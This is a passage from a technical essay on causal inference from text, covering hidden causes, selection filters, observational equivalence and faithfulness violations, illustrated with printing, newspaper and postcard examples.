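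Real corpora can also combine mechanisms. Suppose there is no filter, but Z affects Y and the two also have a hidden common cause. Padding changes nothing in the half of the lines that are already full, so the lines with ampersands in that half still make up 40% of the corpus. The short half could respond in any way, from no ampersands to one in every line, so P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. The observed table can't narrow this range. But Z and Y can't both affect each other in an acyclic graph, so if intervening on each feature changes the other's probability from 0.5, there must be a filter.

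Carey and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of visible variables, hidden causes and filters. Their experimenter first records the value a variable takes naturally and then forces a value on it. At the press, the experimenter would note whether each line came out full before padding it. With the shared hidden cause, 80% of the naturally full lines and 20% of the naturally short ones would have ampersands after the padding, whereas with the direct effect, both groups would be at 80%.

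When there is a filter, the record of natural values can be necessary. Carey and colleagues imagine a phone survey about bank accounts in which income affects who has an account and who has a phone, and having an account makes it easier to get a phone. If the experimenter opens accounts for some people beforehand, some poorer people get phones and enter the survey, so more respondents report that they had no account before the experiment. Experiments that either observe or intervene on each person's account status, but not both, can't detect this structure.

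The main result is a theorem about graphs that summarise the hidden causes and filters behind the visible variables. Some experiment of this kind could tell two causal structures apart if and only if their summary graphs differ. Even when they differ, the two structures may agree on the data from a particular study. For example, every structure can produce features that are independent of each other.

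Passive observation is much weaker than intervention at telling causal graphs apart. Carey and colleagues give two graphs on four visible variables, with different arrangements of hidden causes and filters, that can be distinguished only by intervention. They prove this by turning one graph into the other in steps that never change the distributions it can produce. The first step concerns a filter that acts on a group of variables, where every visible cause of a member is also in the group and no hidden cause of a member affects a visible variable outside it. Such a filter can already create any association within the group, so adding a hidden common cause of the whole group makes no observable difference. Some of the arrows then become redundant and can be removed, followed by the filter. The last step applies a known rule for graphs without filters, treating any remaining filters as visible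 variables.

We need only part of this argument for the ampersand example. The editor's filter acts on Z and Y, the only visible variables, so we can turn the filter model into the hidden-cause model by adding a hidden common cause and removing the filter. This works for any table of two features, not just the one with 0.4 and 0.1. For larger graphs, Carey and colleagues give sufficient conditions for two structures to be observationally equivalent, but no complete test.

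### Why Markov equivalence is too weak when causes are hidden

If all the variables are visible, two graphs that imply the same independences can also produce the same distributions. This may not hold with hidden causes because, as Ansanelli and colleagues stress, a graph with hidden causes can restrict the visible distribution in ways other than independences. Graphs that imply the same independences are still Markov equivalent, but they are observationally equivalent only if they can produce exactly the same set of distributions over the visible variables.

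Suppose half of a set of newspaper articles use British spelling, single quotation marks and day-first dates, and the other half use none of these. One hidden cause, such as a house style, easily explains this pattern. Another graph has three independent hidden causes, each affecting only two of the features. Neither graph implies any independence among the features, so the two are Markov equivalent.

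But the graph with three causes can't produce these articles. Spelling and quotation marks share only one hidden cause. The two features are independent given that cause, yet they always agree, so the cause must determine the spelling. By the same argument, the cause that spelling shares with dates must also determine the spelling. These two causes are independent, so the spelling could never vary. Ansanelli and colleagues use the general fact that variables can be perfectly correlated only if they all have a common ancestor or one of them is an ancestor of the rest.

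Verma and Pearl extended their theorem to hidden variables in 1990, using double-headed arrows for hidden common causes. Carey and colleagues point out that both explanations of the newspapers look the same in this notation, with a double-headed arrow between each pair of features. The Verma–Pearl test is also not enough to establish Markov equivalence when graphs contain these arrows. *Towards Characterizing Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* (2012) gives graphs that have the same links and unshielded colliders but imply different independences.

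#### Inequalities

Some of the extra restrictions are inequalities. Suppose the record includes column width, with C = 1 for narrow columns. Width affects ampersands only by filling the line, while the compositor's unrecorded temperament affects both fullness and ampersands. The graph is C → Z → Y, with a hidden common cause of Z and Y. It implies no independences among C, Z and Y. C and Y stay dependent even among full lines, because Z is a collider between column width and temperament.

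For each line, the hidden circumstances settle whether it would have an ampersand if it were full. Let r be the share of lines that would. This share is the same in narrow and wide columns, because nothing connects column width to the hidden circumstances. The full lines with ampersands in wide columns all belong to this group, so they make up at most r of the wide-column lines. The full lines with "and" in narrow columns all belong to the rest, so they make up at most 1 − r of the narrow-column lines. Therefore

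P(Z = 1, Y = 1 | C = 0) + P(Z = 1, Y = 0 | C = 1) ≤ 1

This is one of Pearl's instrumental inequalities. If the two shares were 70% and 60%, the sum would be 1.3, and column width would also have to affect ampersands in some other way. A graph with an extra arrow from C to Y also implies no independences, but it allows these numbers.

A wrong graph can still pass the test, so the inequalities give decisive evidence only when the corpus violates them. In the first worked example, column width affected ampersands directly, with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125. The two shares add up to 0.125, or to 0.875 if narrow and wide columns are swapped, and both sums are below 1.

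#### Nested Markov constraints

A nested Markov constraint is an independence that would hold in an experiment but that we can check without doing it. Suppose a telegraph company charges a flat rate for some opening telegrams and charges by the word for all other messages. Let F be 1 if the opening telegram went at the flat rate, O be 1 if that telegram was clipped, R be 1 if the reply was clipped, and N be 1 if the first sender's next telegram was clipped. The rate affects the opening telegram, and each message influences the style of the next. The graph is F → O → R → N, with the first sender's taste as a hidden common cause of O and N.

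If someone fixed the style of the reply, the rate for the opening telegram would make no difference to the next one. Nobody has to fix it to check. For each rate f, we can calculate

Σₒ P(O = o | F = f) × P(N = 1 | F = f, O = o, R = 1)

which averages over clipped and unclipped opening telegrams in the proportions that occur at that rate. The graph requires the same answer for both rates. With an extra arrow from F to N, the ordinary independences would be unchanged but the two answers could differ.

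#### How much the independences miss

Ansanelli and colleagues worked out how often such restrictions matter. They counted graphs with hidden causes but no filters, treating graphs as the same if no experiment on the visible variables could distinguish them. They then grouped the graphs into observational equivalence classes.

| Visible variables | Graphs | Observational classes | Classes singled out by independences |
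|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 72 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 7,296 | between 1,253 and 1,444 | 114 |

With four variables, conditional independences single out fewer than 10% of the classes. The ten in the row above is slightly too high, because six of the 15 classes in Ansanelli and colleagues' list imply no independences, which leaves nine. The tenth is the class of the column-width example. Separating it from the other five classes that imply no independences also requires knowing that nothing directly links its first and last variables.

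These counts assume that we know the order of the variables, so that no later variable can cause an earlier one. This removes the ambiguity between chain and fork and makes any two different graphs without hidden causes distinguishable, so all the remaining ambiguity comes from hidden causes. Ansanelli and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that events at particular times have an order, and that lasting conditions, such as a person's health and exercise habits, don't belong in an acyclic graph because they can influence each other.

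However, a reader who has only the text may not know the order in which decisions were made, which can differ from the order of the words on the page. For example, a compositor might choose an ampersand near the start of a line because of a long word at the end. The counts understate the ambiguity for a reader who doesn't know the order of decisions.

Inequalities also become more common as graphs grow. They affect five of the 15 classes with three variables and at least 85% of the classes with four. In *Classifying Causal Structures*, Khanna, Ansanelli and colleagues (2023) counted individual graphs instead, ignoring the names of the variables. Of 2,809 graphs with four visible variables, 1,813 imply nothing beyond independences, 993 (about 35%) imply inequalities, and three remain unresolved. The class count is the better guide to what a reader can learn from text, because a reader can't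 distinguish graphs within a class.

The largest known class with four variables contains at least 2,134 of the 7,296 graphs, and each of these can produce every possible distribution over the four features, so the frequencies of those features in a corpus can't count against any of them. Even when text rules out a graph, as the newspaper articles do, it doesn't identify the hidden cause that remains. The articles show that the spelling, quotation marks and dates have a single source, but that source could be an editor's house style or a template in the publishing software.

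## Same arrows, different hidden cause

The house-style model and the template model of the newspaper articles have the same arrows and differ only in the name of the hidden cause, so no amount of text can distinguish them. The basic proof takes a few lines.

### A hidden variable that takes whole texts as values

Take any string distribution P. Let L be a hidden variable whose values are strings, and let it take each string σ with probability P(σ). Let the text T be an exact copy of L. Then, for every string σ,

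P(T = σ) = P(L = σ) = P(σ)

so the model fits perfectly. In an author-intention model, L is the text that the writer means to write. In a process-constraint model, L is the text that the process forces on the writer. The proof is the same either way.

For example, suppose a telegraph office's archive contains only three messages. Half are "ARRIVING MONDAY", 30% are "ARRIVING MONDAY LOVE" and 20% are "DELAYED". Perhaps customers could write anything, and these were the messages they wanted to send. Or perhaps the office sold only ready-made messages, and the clerk gave each customer whichever form was on top of the pile. In both cases, the messages have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If each message also depends on the ones before it, we can treat the whole archive as one long string, and the proof still works.

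An older theorem about common causes leads to the same conclusion. *When are probabilistic explanations possible* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) proved that a hidden variable can make a set of two-valued features independent exactly when the features have a joint distribution, a probability for every combination of their values. *Probabilistic causality in space and time* (Suppes, 1988) adds that the hidden variable can always be one that determines every feature, as L does. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* (Suppes, de Barros and Oas, 1996) reports that the result also holds for continuous quantities.

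A joint distribution doesn't always exist. Suppose one catalogue of a publisher's books records whether the spelling and dates are British or American, a second records the dates and quotation marks, and a third records the spelling and quotation marks. In every catalogue, one feature is always British and the other American. Three features with two possible values can't all differ from each other, so no joint distribution or common cause fits all three catalogues. Physicists can face this problem in quantum experiments, where they can't measure every quantity at once. It can't arise for a reader with the complete text, because every feature comes from the same string.

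The name of a hidden variable therefore does not affect the text. A hidden fair coin produced the ampersand table when each feature had a probability of 0.887 in one kind of job and 0.113 in the other. We can turn the process-constraint model into the author-intention model by renaming "narrow column" to "compact taste" and keeping every number the same.

L has as many values as there are texts, but most patterns need far fewer. Montúfar (2010), in *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces*, showed that a hidden cause needs q^(N−1) states to produce every possible distribution over N features with q values each, provided that q is a prime or a power of a prime. Two yes-or-no features need two states, three need four, and twenty need 524,288. This is enough for yes-or-no features because each state can fix every feature but the last and give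 the last its own probability.

*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) puts no limit on the number of states a hidden variable can have, because any limit would be an untested assumption about something nobody has measured. *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (2021) shows that a known limit can make a model testable.

### Two hidden causes or one

A more realistic model of the printed lines might include both causes. Suppose 20% of lines come from writers who prefer compact text and 37.5% are set in narrow columns, independently of each other. If at least one cause is present, the line is full with probability 0.887 and, independently, has an ampersand with probability 0.887. If neither is present, both probabilities are 0.113. Neither is present in 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% of lines, so this model produces the same table as the coin.

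Evans proved a general rule that covers this case. Suppose two hidden causes have no causes of their own, and one of them affects only features that the other also affects. We can then delete the first without changing the set of distributions that the graph can produce. The proof combines the two causes into one. In the example, the combined cause has four states:

| State | Share of lines |
|---|---|
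| compact taste, narrow column | 7.5% |
| compact taste, wide column | 12.5% |
| open taste, narrow column | 30% |
| open taste, wide column | 50% |

The hidden cause can be the author's taste, with four values at these frequencies, or the page design, with four values at the same frequencies. A model with both intention and constraint is therefore observationally equivalent to a model with either one alone.

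This works in both directions only because taste and column width affect the same features. Suppose the writer's taste also affects the choice between "i" and "y", but column width doesn't. We can still delete column width, since taste affects everything that column width affects. If we delete taste, though, nothing links the y's to the ampersands. A historian who found that the y's and ampersands went together could then rule out column width as the only hidden cause, provided they already knew that it doesn't affect the choice between "i" and "y".

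Evans also showed how to simplify a hidden cause that has causes of its own. Suppose the writer's taste affects the features only through the column, because writers who like compact pages ask for narrow columns. Taste and a chance factor, such as which paper the printer has in stock, determine the width. We can therefore draw arrows directly from taste to fullness and ampersands, and replace the column with the chance factor. Taste and the chance factor are now hidden causes of the same features, so we can delete one of them. We can't tell from the text whether the writer chose each ampersand or chose a column that forced the compositor to use it.

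A hidden cause that affects only one visible feature is also redundant. It makes that feature more random but doesn't link it to anything else, and the feature's own probabilities can already account for that randomness.

### Marginalized DAGs

These simplifications leave the marginalized DAG, which Evans introduced. It has a node for each visible variable and an arrow from one visible variable to another if the first affects the second directly or only through hidden variables. It also has a group for each set of visible variables that share a hidden common cause, unless the set is part of a larger group. Unlike a double-headed arrow, a group can contain more than two variables. The graph doesn't include the hidden variables or their names.

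With two visible variables, Z and Y, only six marginalized DAGs are possible. There can be no arrow, an arrow from Z to Y or an arrow from Y to Z, each with or without a shared hidden cause. Any causal story about tastes, columns, editors and presses reduces to one of these six, as long as it doesn't involve a filter. The author-intention model, the process-constraint model and the model with both causes all reduce to the same one, which has no arrow and the single group {Z, Y}.

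Evans proved that two graphs with the same marginalized DAG can produce exactly the same distributions over the visible variables, even after any intervention on those variables. Padding every line or changing every "and" to an ampersand therefore can't distinguish taste from column width as the hidden cause.

The same goes for counterfactual questions about the visible features, such as whether a line would still have had an ampersand if the printer had padded it. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows how to remove variables from a causal model without changing the answer to any interventional or counterfactual question about the others. Under certain conditions, the method works even if variables affect each other in a loop, as they would if full lines led to ampersands and ampersands made room for more words.

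Recording another variable, such as the printing house named on the title page, may not help. In one model, each house has its own mix of column widths. In another, each house trains its compositors to prefer a compact or an open page. Both models have arrows from the house to Z and Y, and both have the group {Z, Y}. Sending a manuscript to a different house might change the share of ampersands, but we couldn't tell whether the columns or the training caused the change. Comparing Caxton's books with Pynson's raises the same problem.

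#### Comparing experiments

In *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) proved the converse of Evans's result. If two graphs have different marginalized DAGs, interventions on the visible variables can distinguish them. Carey and colleagues' theorem extends this to corpora with filters.

Evans had thought that some graphs with different marginalized DAGs could not be told apart. Ansanelli and colleagues explain that Evans considered each experiment separately, but some graphs can only be told apart by comparing experiments. Their example can be applied to the newspaper articles, in which spelling, quotation marks and dates are always all British or all American. Two graphs can produce these articles. In one, a house style affects all three features. In the other, three hidden causes each affect two of the features,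 and the spelling also affects the dates, perhaps because an editor who sees "colour" puts the day first.

Now suppose someone gives every article British spelling before the editor sees it. The quotation marks and dates still match each other, and half of the articles have the British version of both. Each graph can produce this result too, but the second can't produce both results with the same mechanisms. For all three features to match in the original articles, the dates have to follow the spelling. After the change, every date would be British, but half the quotation marks would still be American.

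These experiments require only partial control over the text. Ansanelli and colleagues show that, without filters, the experimenter only needs to be able to force each variable to one of its values, as long as the experiments cover every combination of variables. For example, a printer might be able to pad short lines but not shorten full ones. The experimenter also doesn't have to record what value a variable would have had naturally.

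### Making the columns wide

Separating taste from column width requires changing the hidden cause, for example by resetting every line in a wide column. With the fair-coin numbers, P(Y = 1) then falls from 0.5 to 0.113 in the process-constraint model and stays at 0.5 in the author-intention model. If all the writers adopted an open taste instead, P(Y = 1) would fall to 0.113 in the author-intention model and stay at 0.5 in the process-constraint model.

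| Model | Ampersands in the original corpus | All columns wide | All writers with an open taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| process constraint | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.5 |
| author intention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.113 |
| both causes | 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.403 |

In the model with both causes, 20% of lines still come from writers with a compact taste after the columns become wide, so the share of ampersands is 0.2 × 0.887 + 0.8 × 0.113 = 0.268. If the writers change instead, 37.5% of lines still come from narrow columns, and the share is 0.375 × 0.887 + 0.625 × 0.113 = 0.403.

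The same ampersand table can give shares other than 0.113. The first worked example produced it from different probabilities, and there the share fell to 0.125. But in any process-constraint model with two column widths and no other link between the features, the share must fall to 0.2 or less. Ampersands appear in 20% of short lines, which may be a mixture of lines from narrow and wide columns. Within each width, short and full lines are equally likely to have an ampersand. Wide columns have fewer ampersands than narrow ones, so their share can't be higher than the mixture's 20%. The author-intention model predicts 50%, so the experiment could distinguish the two models even if nobody knew how strongly column width affects ampersands.

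The result could still mislead if the compositors had worked in narrow columns for years and come to use ampersands out of habit. They might keep using them in wide columns, just as some people still type two spaces after a full stop on a computer. The share would then stay near 50%, even though a production constraint had created the pattern. The experiment shows what sustains the pattern now, which may differ from what started it.

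### Features linked only in pairs

A production constraint can replace an intention in a model only if it can affect the same features. Suppose no house style or template covers all three features of the newspaper articles, and the only hidden causes are three independent software settings. An autocorrect setting affects spelling and quotation marks, a language setting affects spelling and dates, and a layout setting affects quotation marks and dates.

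As the previous section showed, hidden causes that link features only in pairs can't produce a set of articles in which the three features always match and half are British. *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2016) gives a different proof, which also works when the features don't match perfectly.

In a hypothetical second newspaper, one computer supplies the language setting for spelling and another supplies it for dates. The two computers are independent, and each uses British and American settings as often as the original computer did. Quotation marks still share the autocorrect setting with spelling and the layout setting with dates, so each of these pairs matches as often as before. If both pairs always match, spelling must always match dates. But spelling and dates no longer share a setting, so they are independent and match only half the time. This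 contradiction rules out the three settings as the explanation for the original articles.

Suppose each feature is still British in half of the articles, but the features match only most of the time. At the second newspaper, spelling and dates differ in half of the articles. Whenever they differ, one of them also differs from the quotation marks. The mismatch rate between spelling and quotation marks and the mismatch rate between dates and quotation marks must therefore add up to at least 50%. If all the pairs match equally often, each pair can match in at most 75% of articles. A corpus where every pair matches in 80% of articles would refute the model with three settings, but a single house style could easily produce it.

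The limit can also be expressed in terms of α, the share of articles in which all three features match. Suppose the other six combinations are equally common. Any two features match in two of those six, so they match in α + (1 − α)/3 of the articles. If α is above 0.625, this is more than 75%, and the three settings can't produce the corpus. *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* also describes models that can produce it for every α up to 0.5, and leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.625 undecided.

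Some patterns that satisfy this inequality are also impossible. Suppose every heading in a manual has exactly one of bold, italics and capitals, and each appears in a third of the headings. Three hidden causes that each affect two of these features can't produce this pattern. The proof again imagines extra copies of the features:

1. The extra bold shares a hidden cause only with the original capitals, the extra italics only with the original bold, and the extra capitals only with the original italics.
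2. The extra features share no causes with each other, so all three are present in 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 of cases.
3. Bold and capitals never appear together, so when the extra bold is present, the original capitals are absent. In the same way, the extra italics exclude the original bold, and the extra capitals exclude the original italics.
4. At least one heading in 27 would therefore have none of the three features. But every heading has exactly one.

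Evans proved that, when the visible features don't affect each other, two graphs that differ in which groups of features share a hidden cause can't produce exactly the same set of distributions. Text can therefore count against a hypothesis about which features a hidden cause affects, but it can't show what the cause is. Three tastes that each affected two features would fail the same tests as the three software settings, and a template that affected all three features would pass them, as a house style would.

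### The relabelling objection

The hidden variable L is only meant to show that text can't rule out every author-intention model or every process-constraint model, so it doesn't need to be plausible. Renaming it without changing the numbers may seem trivial, and because it simply copies the text, it doesn't explain much. It fits any corpus, including gibberish, and if it stands for the writer's intention, the writer must have intended every typing error. On its own, it also can't predict what would happen if the writer or the press changed.

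The ampersand models, however, are different theories. The "narrow column" model predicts an ampersand share of 11.3% after the columns become wide, while the "compact taste" model predicts 50%. A change of wording alone, like converting a column's width from inches to centimetres, would change no predictions. The redundancy theorem also covers more than renaming, because it applies to models with different numbers of hidden causes.

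Critics could also reply that real intentions and constraints are more limited than the theorems allow. This is a better objection, because renaming works only if a taste could affect the same features as column width, and in the same ways. Column width can plausibly affect ampersands and hyphens, but it is unlikely to affect whether a writer puts the day or the month first.

Assumptions about how a cause works can matter too. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* includes a theorem about a hidden cause that has to affect two features symmetrically. Suppose fullness and ampersands must have equal probability in every kind of column, as they do in the model with the fair coin. Columns with many full lines then also have many ampersands, so the two features can't be negatively correlated. If full lines mostly had "and" and short lines mostly had ampersands,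 that would rule out this model. Someone who assumed that columns act symmetrically, but didn't assume this of tastes, would then have to conclude that taste was the cause, even though the text alone couldn't justify the assumption about columns.

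## Faithfulness and writers who compensate for constraints

The Markov condition requires two features with no causal connection to be independent, so a correlation is evidence of some causal connection. But the condition doesn't require connected features to be associated, so a missing correlation isn't evidence for or against one. As Zhang and Spirtes (2008) point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables satisfies the condition whatever independences the data contain.

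Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a reader can treat a missing correlation as evidence of a missing cause. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

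Faithfulness is a strong assumption. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) note in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that four variables can show 18,300 different patterns of independence, of which directed acyclic graphs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000.

### Tight space on a postcard

Suppose a historian has a large collection of postcards in different sizes and measures how tight the space is on each card (C), how wordy the message is (W) and how heavily the writer abbreviated (A). Tight space directly increases abbreviation, because short forms fit better. It also makes writers less wordy, and shorter messages need fewer abbreviations.

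Each variable is standardised, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With e_W and e_A as independent random influences, the true model is

W = −0.75C + e_W

A = 0.6C + 0.8W + e_A

Tightening the space by one standard deviation directly raises abbreviation by 0.6. It also lowers wordiness by 0.75, which lowers abbreviation by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the total effect of C on A is zero.

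The correlation between C and A is therefore 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The correlation between W and A is 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.75) = 0.35, because wordy messages tend to be on roomy cards. To find the correlation between C and A with W held fixed, we subtract the part that runs through W and rescale:

[0 − (−0.75 × 0.35)] / √[(1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.35²)] = 0.2625 / 0.6196 = 0.42

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation with the third variable held fixed |
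|---|---|---|
| C and W | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| W and A | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| C and A | 0 | 0.42 |

The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring graphs from independences, starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given some of the others. Here it removes only the link between C and A, leaving C — W — A. If W were the middle of a chain or fork, C and A would be associated. They are independent, so the algorithm makes W a collider, giving C → W ← A.

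A learner that assumes faithfulness and no hidden causes thus wrongly concludes that tight space does not affect abbreviation and that abbreviation affects wordiness. The direct effect of tight space shows up when wordiness is held fixed, but the learner's graph also predicts an association there, because conditioning on a collider creates one. If the variables are normally distributed, the false graph fits the data perfectly, so collecting more postcards won't reveal the error.

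The first mistake does no harm as long as writers keep adjusting, because giving everyone smaller cards would leave the amount of abbreviation unchanged. But if the messages were dictated, so that nobody could shorten them, smaller cards would lead to more abbreviation. The second mistake matters when someone asks writers to be brief. Abbreviation would fall by 0.8 for each standard deviation that wordiness falls, whereas the false graph predicts no change. Allowing for hidden causes would stop the learner from concluding that A affects W, but the learner would still wrongly conclude that W doesn't affect A.

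Cancellation can also conceal a large total effect if one of the causes is hidden. In an example from Robins and colleagues, smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72. A hidden factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers the disease measure by 0.8. Since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, smoking and disease are uncorrelated.

### Writers who aim for cancellation

The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects have zero probability of cancelling exactly if their strengths come from a smooth probability distribution. Boeken and Forré (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, proved a related result that doesn't require linear effects. For any graph, there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one, and a small enough change never makes a faithful distribution unfaithful. This also holds with hidden variables, if faithfulness is required only among the visible ones.

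These results don't show that cancellation is rare in practice. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line has zero probability of being rational, but people use rational numbers all the time because they don't pick numbers at random.

Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water varies with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in the slugs' muscle cells work together to keep the salt balance inside the cells steady. The water's saltiness affects the cells in several ways, but the salt balance inside them is statistically independent of it over the range the slugs normally encounter. Slugs with badly matched mechanisms tended to die, so evolution favoured mechanisms whose effects cancel.

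The argument also applies to writers with a purpose. Suppose the postcard writers know that their readers will tolerate only a certain number of abbreviations. On a smaller card, they cut words until abbreviation returns to its usual level. If the direct effect of tight space were 0.4 instead of 0.6, they would cut wordiness by only 0.5, and the effects would cancel again, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The writers cause this cancellation by adjusting one effect to offset the other. Zhang and Spirtes generally consider exact cancellation unlikely, but they accept an exception that the economist Kevin Hoover described in macroeconomic policy.

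Kennaway simulated a controller, a device that keeps some quantity at a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The correlation between the outside disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999, although neither directly affects the other. Both directly affect the controlled quantity, but their correlations with it were only 0.043 and 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero in this simulation. Changing the strengths of the effects does not remove the pattern.

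A compositor who has to fill every line of prose exactly also compensates for a constraint, by abbreviating. The number of letters saved would rise with how far the words would otherwise have overrun the line. Neither quantity would correlate with the gap at the margin, because that gap is always zero. A reader who assumed faithfulness could conclude from the finished pages that abbreviation has nothing to do with making lines fit.

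### Spelling rules without exceptions

Fixed rules can break faithfulness even when no effects cancel. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the general case, a chain X → Y → Z in which X completely determines Y. For example, let X be a book's edition (British or American), Y the spelling ("colour" or "color"), and Z whether the line overflows. The extra letter in "colour" makes overflow more likely, and the edition affects overflow only through the spelling.

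The spelling never varies within an edition, so spelling and overflow are independent given the edition. Edition and overflow are also independent given the spelling, as in any chain. The PC algorithm therefore removes both links and leaves overflow unconnected to anything, even though lines with "colour" overflow more often. To show that the spelling, rather than something else about the edition, causes the extra overflow, the historian would need exceptions, such as American copies that accidentally have "colour".

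A fixed rule can also make a visible feature look like the cause when the real cause is hidden. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, describe a structure that could easily arise in newspapers. Suppose a newspaper's country influences its unrecorded house style, which determines the spelling without exception and also influences the date format. If the spelling perfectly identifies the style, then once we know the spelling, knowing the country doesn't help us predict the date format. A learner that assumes faithfulness, and is given that the country comes first, infers that the spelling causes the date format and that no hidden cause affects both.

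When a rule depends on two factors, neither factor may correlate with the outcome on its own. Many British publishers put single quotation marks around a quotation and double marks around a quotation inside it, and American publishers do the reverse. If half the quotations in a corpus are British and half are nested, independently of each other, single marks appear half the time in each country and at each level of nesting. Neither country nor nesting alone predicts the marks, although together they determine them. These correlations stay at zero even if 10% of writers break the rule at random. If nested quotations are rarer, as they would be in most real corpora, country does predict the marks, because most British quotations have single marks and most American ones have double marks. Nesting still doesn't predict them, as long as half the quotations are British.

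### Correlations too weak to see

Even if faithfulness holds exactly, a historian with a limited number of postcards can mistake a weak correlation for none. Suppose the effect of tight space on wordiness is −0.74 instead of −0.75. The correlation between C and A is then 0.6 − 0.592 = 0.008. With 10,000 postcards the standard error is about 0.01, so the correlation would be indistinguishable from zero and the learner would probably make the same two mistakes. A million postcards would be enough to detect this correlation, but not the correlation of 0.0008 that remains if the effect is −0.749.

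Robins and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution. For any particular faithful distribution, some sample size is large enough to make mistakes unlikely, but no single sample size is large enough for all faithful distributions. Since the historian doesn't know which distribution produced the postcards, she can't be sure in advance that any number of them will be enough. The result applies when there may be hidden common causes, or when there are none but the order of the variables is unknown, though randomised experiments avoid the problem.

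A Bayesian might reply that these near-cancellations are less probable the closer they are to exact. Robins and colleagues agree that this holds for a fixed, smooth prior, but not for one that puts enough weight on near-cancellation relative to the sample size. A prior of the second kind is reasonable for writers who try to offset a constraint.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-violations are. They generated random graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew each effect's strength uniformly from −1 to 1. Nearly all the graphs had at least one correlation, with or without other variables held fixed, that the graph allows to differ from zero but that was below 0.1 in absolute value. About 90% had one below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. With a million texts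 the standard error is about 0.001, so most of these graphs would contain an association too weak to detect reliably.

Many near-violations involve no cancellation. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so no effects can cancel, but some will be weak. Uhler and colleagues proved that among trees with p variables, the share with an association below a threshold λ is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1). For 101 features of a text and a threshold of 0.01, the share is at least 63%.

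The figures would be lower if strong effects were more common than in a uniform distribution. A single violation may also be harmless. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example that violates faithfulness, yet an algorithm still finds the right graph because it never tests the misleading independence. But *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* found that near-violations are more likely with many hidden variables, and a text usually has many unrecorded influences.

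### Detecting violations and assuming less

Only some violations of faithfulness can be detected from the data. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a case with the same structure as the postcards. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects cancel exactly, the data fit a false graph in which the pill and thrombosis both affect pregnancy. No test of independence can detect the mistake, because the false graph is faithful to the data.

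Recording one more variable can change this. Suppose long messages lead to abbreviation only because the writer's hand gets tired, and the handwriting shows how tired it was (T). The true graph now has W → T → A in place of W → A. The learner again removes the link between C and A, and it correctly removes the C–T and W–A links. This leaves the path C — W — T — A. The learner had to condition on W to separate C from T, and on T to separate W from A, so neither W nor T can be a collider. The path is therefore open, and C and A should be associated. They are independent in the data, so no graph is faithful to the data.

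Zhang and Spirtes proved that a violation can go undetected only if the true graph contains a triangle, three variables that are all joined to each other. They assume that the data include every common cause and that the true graph has no superfluous arrows. The sea slugs' graph has no triangle, so the violation would be detectable if biologists measured the activity of both pumps. Andersen gets the theorem backwards and thinks that the violation would escape detection because the triangle is missing.

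Zhang and Spirtes also describe a cautious version of the PC algorithm. It checks more of the sets that make two variables independent, and gives no answer about a possible collider if the sets give conflicting results. In simulations by Joseph Ramsey, this version was more accurate than the original even when faithfulness held, because it also gave no answer in many cases where faithfulness was nearly violated.

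Other researchers replace faithfulness with weaker assumptions, for example that the true graph has the fewest arrows among graphs that satisfy the Markov condition. *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adapts several of these to allow for hidden common causes. It proves that whenever some graph is faithful to the data, the weaker assumptions select exactly the graphs that faithfulness selects. This is an advantage if the faithful graph is the true one, but for the postcards it isn't, so the weaker assumptions lead to the same false collider.

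Weaker faithfulness assumptions can help with the quotation marks, where no graph is faithful. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) proposes an assumption that makes such cases detectable by looking at three variables together, though the assumption doesn't always settle the direction of the arrows. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in such cases any of the three variables could be the collider. For quotation marks, a historian can rule out two of the three, since the marks don't determine a publisher's country or whether a quotation is nested.

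According to *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), the guarantee that Robins and colleagues showed to be impossible becomes possible under the stronger assumption that every association the graph allows is larger than some fixed threshold, however small. This assumption rules out near-cancellation, so it is least plausible for writers who compensate on purpose.

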